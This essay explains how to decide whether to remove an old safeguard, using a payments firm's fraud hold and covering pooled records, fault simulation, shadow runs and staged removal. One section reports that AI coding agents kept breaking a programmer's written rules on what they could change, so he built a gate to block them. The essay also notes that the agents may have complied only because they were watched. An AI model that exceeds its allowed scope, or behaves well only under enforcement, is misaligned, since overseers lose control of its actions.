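The payments firm could instead watch the hold until a real fraud occurs. With an average of 0.2 frauds a year, the chance of seeing at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−0.2t). For a 95 per cent chance, e^(−0.2t) must equal 0.05, so t is ln 20 ÷ 0.2, or about 15 years.

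Pooling records with similar firms is faster. Fifty firms would expect ten frauds a year between them, so they would need ln 20 ÷ 10 years, or about 109 days. But the firms have to be alike in ways that matter, such as payout size and the checks their banks make, and they have to face separate thieves. If one gang attacks all 50 firms in the same week, the pooled records may show no fraud in the other 51 weeks.

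Pooling does not make it cheaper to run the trial with the hold switched off. Whether one firm waits 15 years or 50 firms wait 109 days, they should expect about three frauds, which would cost 6 million in total. It would be much better to leave the hold on and count the thefts it stops.

Seeing no fraud in either trial would not justify deleting the hold. The phone calls cost 5,000 a year, so they break even if they stop one 2 million theft every 400 years. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 1,200 years without a fraud to show that frauds were rarer than that.

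| Aim | One firm | 50 similar firms |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing a fraud, if each firm has one every five years on average | 15 years | 109 days |
| A clean record long enough to show that the hold costs more than it saves | About 1,200 years | About 24 years |

### Simulating the harm

Simulating fraud can show within days what a rule does. In fault injection, engineers cause a failure or stage an attack to see what stops it. The payments firm could do this in a copy of its system that moves no real money. An engineer would play the thief and try to redirect a test seller's payout of 12,000, once with the hold and once without it.

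She should then vary the attack, for example by asking for two payouts of 6,000, waiting eight days after changing the bank details, or changing the seller's phone number first. The decision record shows that the hold covers only payouts above 10,000 within seven days of a change, so the first two attacks would get past it. The test also has to include the staff, because the hold fails if they ring the new number instead of the old one.

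Simulations cover only the frauds somebody imagined, which is their main weakness. An engineer working from the fraud report would probably not simulate a frightened seller unless the staff who make the calls told her about such cases. A simulation also can't show how often an attack happens, so the firm still needs a rough estimate of the frequency to decide whether the hold is worth its cost.

A language model can help produce ideas for what to test. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plants faults of a chosen type in a program and then writes tests to catch them. When used for privacy faults in 10,795 pieces of Android code, it produced 9,095 faulty versions and 571 tests. Engineers accepted 73 per cent of the tests in trials, but judged only 36 per cent relevant to privacy. The payments firm could ask for faults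 that would let a thief redirect a payout, though somebody would have to remove the irrelevant ones.

Testing with a few realistic attacks can leave most checks untested. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, the independent researcher Hill (2026) disabled, one at a time, the 112 checks in a program he had written to reject false evidence files. Neither his tests nor his 16 simulated attacks detected the loss of 75 of them. The simulated attacks alone detected only 10 of the 112 disabled checks.

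Hill then repaired four faults he had found by hand and added tests for them, but his tests still covered only 37 of the original checks. After he wrote a separate test for each uncovered check, the tests covered 112 of the 119 checks the program then had. These are one person's measurements of his own software, but they suggest that testing only for past attacks protects poorly against new ones, as Knight Capital found in 2012.

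Hill also reports that his measuring tools indicated success seven times when they had measured nothing. The payments firm can guard against this by first running the simulated theft with every safeguard off. If the money doesn't move, the simulation is broken, and a blocked theft in the other runs wouldn't be evidence that a safeguard stopped it.

### Switching off the backups

The firm also has to test the hold without its backups. Suppose the engineer simulates two thefts, one using an account in the thief's own name and the other using an account the thief opened in the seller's name. The bank's name check can stop only the first.

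| Payout hold | Bank's name check | Account in the thief's name | Account in the seller's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Blocked | Blocked |
| Off | On | Blocked | Money stolen |
| On | Off | Blocked | Blocked |
| Off | Off | Money stolen | Money stolen |

If she tried only the first theft and left the bank's check on, the check would stop the theft even with the hold deleted, so she wouldn't see what the deletion had removed. Trying the same theft with the check off shows that the hold works. The second theft shows that the hold is more than a backup, because the bank's check can't stop it. The firm can't switch off its bank's real check, so the test system would need a stand-in that approves every name.

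Once the firm knows that the hold backs up the bank's check against a particular theft, it can ask how reliable that check is. Suppose that every fraud uses an account in the thief's name, and that the check misses one in 20. The hold then saves 5 per cent of 400,000, or 20,000 a year, which is more than the 5,000 a year it costs in phone calls. If the check misses only one in 100, the hold saves 4,000 a year, and the firm could reasonably drop it.

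Testing every combination of safeguards on and off takes four tests for two safeguards, 16 for four, and 1,024 for ten. Testing pairs is a compromise that needs fewer tests. Ten safeguards have 45 pairs, which is manageable if the tests are automatic. *Semantic Completeness for Correct Maintenance* (2026) describes a test of 21 connections in AnyIO, a Python library, that disabled each connection alone and then all 210 possible pairs. The library's tests detected every case, so disabling two connections together never hid the effects. But if three safeguards each stop the same theft, switching off any two has no visible effect because the third still stops it.

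A firm that doesn't have time to test every combination should at least switch off everything else that might stop the same harm, then test the rule alone.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, a rule stays in force while the software logs what would have happened without it. Whenever the payout hold stopped a payment, the log would record when and where the money would have gone, and staff would add what they learned from the call. After a year, the firm would have about 400 entries to search for sellers who had never changed their bank details or who had sounded frightened. A reviewer would learn much more from these entries than from the share of payouts that staff eventually released.

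A shadow run puts no money at risk, but rare events take just as long to appear, and the log can't include the thieves whom the hold deters. The log also records only the first step of what would have happened. For example, it can show that a payout would have left the firm, but not whether the bank would then have refused it.

Shadow runs are particularly useful for comparing a rule with a narrower replacement. Suppose the firm is considering a hold that would stop only 60 payouts a year. It could keep the old hold in force and log what the new one would do. The old hold would stop 340 payouts a year that the new one would let through, and staff could check whether any of the calls about those payouts had uncovered a problem. They would soon learn about common problems, but they would learn little about rare thefts from a year in which none occurred.

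### A check that had caught nothing

In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, the programmer Meiklejohn (2026) describes removing a check from his own project after reviewing its record. He had built the check, which he called a permit gate, because AI agents kept breaking his written rules. Each proposed change needed a file that listed which parts of the project it could alter, its risk level and the tests that supported it. Riskier changes also needed proof that the tests had passed.

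The proof became invalid whenever the main version of the project changed, so the agents had to run the same slow tests again, sometimes five or six times for one change. Meiklejohn looked at the last 100 automatic runs, which covered about a week. The gate had blocked four changes, each because a test had failed. Separate jobs that ran the same tests on every change had also caught all four. The gate had never blocked a change for altering the wrong part of the project or breaking the rules on risk.

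The record is good evidence that the repeated tests were unnecessary. The gate ran the same commands as the other jobs, so it was unlikely to catch a fault that they missed. Meiklejohn could see this from how the system worked, without a long trial.

The record is much weaker evidence about the limits on what agents could alter. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a violation are compatible with violations in up to 3 per cent of runs. The agents may also have stayed within the limits because they knew the gate would block them. To find out, Meiklejohn could have stopped enforcing the limits but kept logging violations. He could also have kept the limits and dropped only the repeated tests, which accounted for most of the cost he describes.

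His decision was still reasonable, because he had built the gate himself and knew why it existed. He kept the scripts and the old permit files, so he could restore the gate if agents started making changes outside their tasks. The same record would not justify removing a check on payments, where a single violation could lose a large sum.

### Removing a rule in stages

A firm that has decided to remove a rule can first remove it for a small group and keep a quick way to restore it. The payments firm might drop the hold for 5 per cent of sellers, wait a month, then extend the change. This would quickly reveal common problems, such as a report that depends on the hold's records.

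A one-month trial with 5 per cent of sellers would reveal almost nothing about fraud. The firm would expect one fraud every 100 years in a group that size, so the chance of seeing one in a month is less than one in 1,000. Removing the rule in stages limits the damage from a mistake, but a month without fraud is no reason to think that the next stage is safe.

An engineer can put the four lines back in minutes, but restoring the rule won't recover money already paid to a thief. To limit the loss, the firm could begin the test with payouts only slightly above 10,000 and cap the total that any seller can receive without a call.

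Restoring a rule should be tested too. Knight Capital made its flood of orders worse by removing the new code from the working servers. The payments firm should switch the hold off and on again in its test system, then repeat the simulated theft to confirm that the hold still works. It should also set a date for deleting the old code, because a disabled hold left in the program could be reactivated by accident, as Knight's Power Peg code was after nine years.

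### A removal procedure

Doing all this for every old rule would be wasteful. Infrastructure as Code describes a retreat participant who gave agents a lot of freedom because mistakes in his team's product were easy to find and fix. Participants who ran live systems let agents diagnose problems but usually not fix them. The blog's author thought both had judged their situations correctly.

A firm can apply the same reasoning to removing rules. Even if it doesn't know what a rule is for, it can usually work out what the rule can affect. The four lines of the hold can affect whether a payout is released, while an approval step for a newsletter can't. This gives the firm a rough upper limit on the harm it could do by removing a rule by mistake.

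| Worst plausible harm | Example | What to do before removal |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | An approval step for the office newsletter | Tell the people who use it, delete it and keep a copy |
| Small but permanent | A rule that keeps old event photos | Ask who uses them, and delay the deletion for a month |
| Large but easy to undo | A check that stops the website from showing wrong prices, if the firm can cancel the orders | Simulate the fault, then remove the check in stages |
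| Large and permanent | The payout hold | Follow the full procedure below |

For a rule like the payout hold, the firm should:

1. Spend a fixed time, such as two days, looking for the reason and asking the staff who apply the rule what it has stopped.
2. Check that the rule still works. If it has broken, as the lead reminder in Boston had, the firm may need to repair it.
3. List the harms it could prevent and simulate each one, with the rule on and off.
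4. Repeat the simulations with the backups off, and confirm that the harm happens when everything is off.
5. Compare the cost of keeping the rule with the expected loss from removing it. The person responsible for the loss should make the decision, not the person with a target for speed.
6. Remove the rule in stages, with a limit on losses and a tested way back.
7. Record what the firm removed and why, and set a date for deleting any disabled code.

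A firm can justifiably delete a rule without knowing its purpose when the worst plausible harm is small and reversible. Researching the newsletter step for two days would probably cost more than any misprint the step prevents. Chesterton's requirement to explain a rule before removing it is too strict in such cases.

Removing a rule without knowing its history can also be justified when keeping it is dangerous. If a trading firm finds an old function that can still send orders, it should first make sure that nothing can start the function, rather than leave it active while somebody spends months looking for its history. The firm should then test the removal and delete the code.

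The hardest case is a rule that might prevent serious harm but whose reason nobody can find. The firm then has to compare the cost of keeping the rule with the losses it might prevent. If an approval step costs 50,000 a year and could prevent at most 100,000 a year in losses, removing it makes sense once the firm is more than 50 per cent sure that the step is waste. For the payout hold, the firm would need to be almost 99 per cent sure. A few failed searches for the reason and a quiet year would fall far short of that, but a convincing set of simulations might be enough if the hold stopped nothing even with the backups off.

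If the simulations show that the hold stops a theft, the firm can record this even if it never finds the original fraud report. The next reviewer will have a reason for keeping the hold and a test to repeat when the bank changes its checks.
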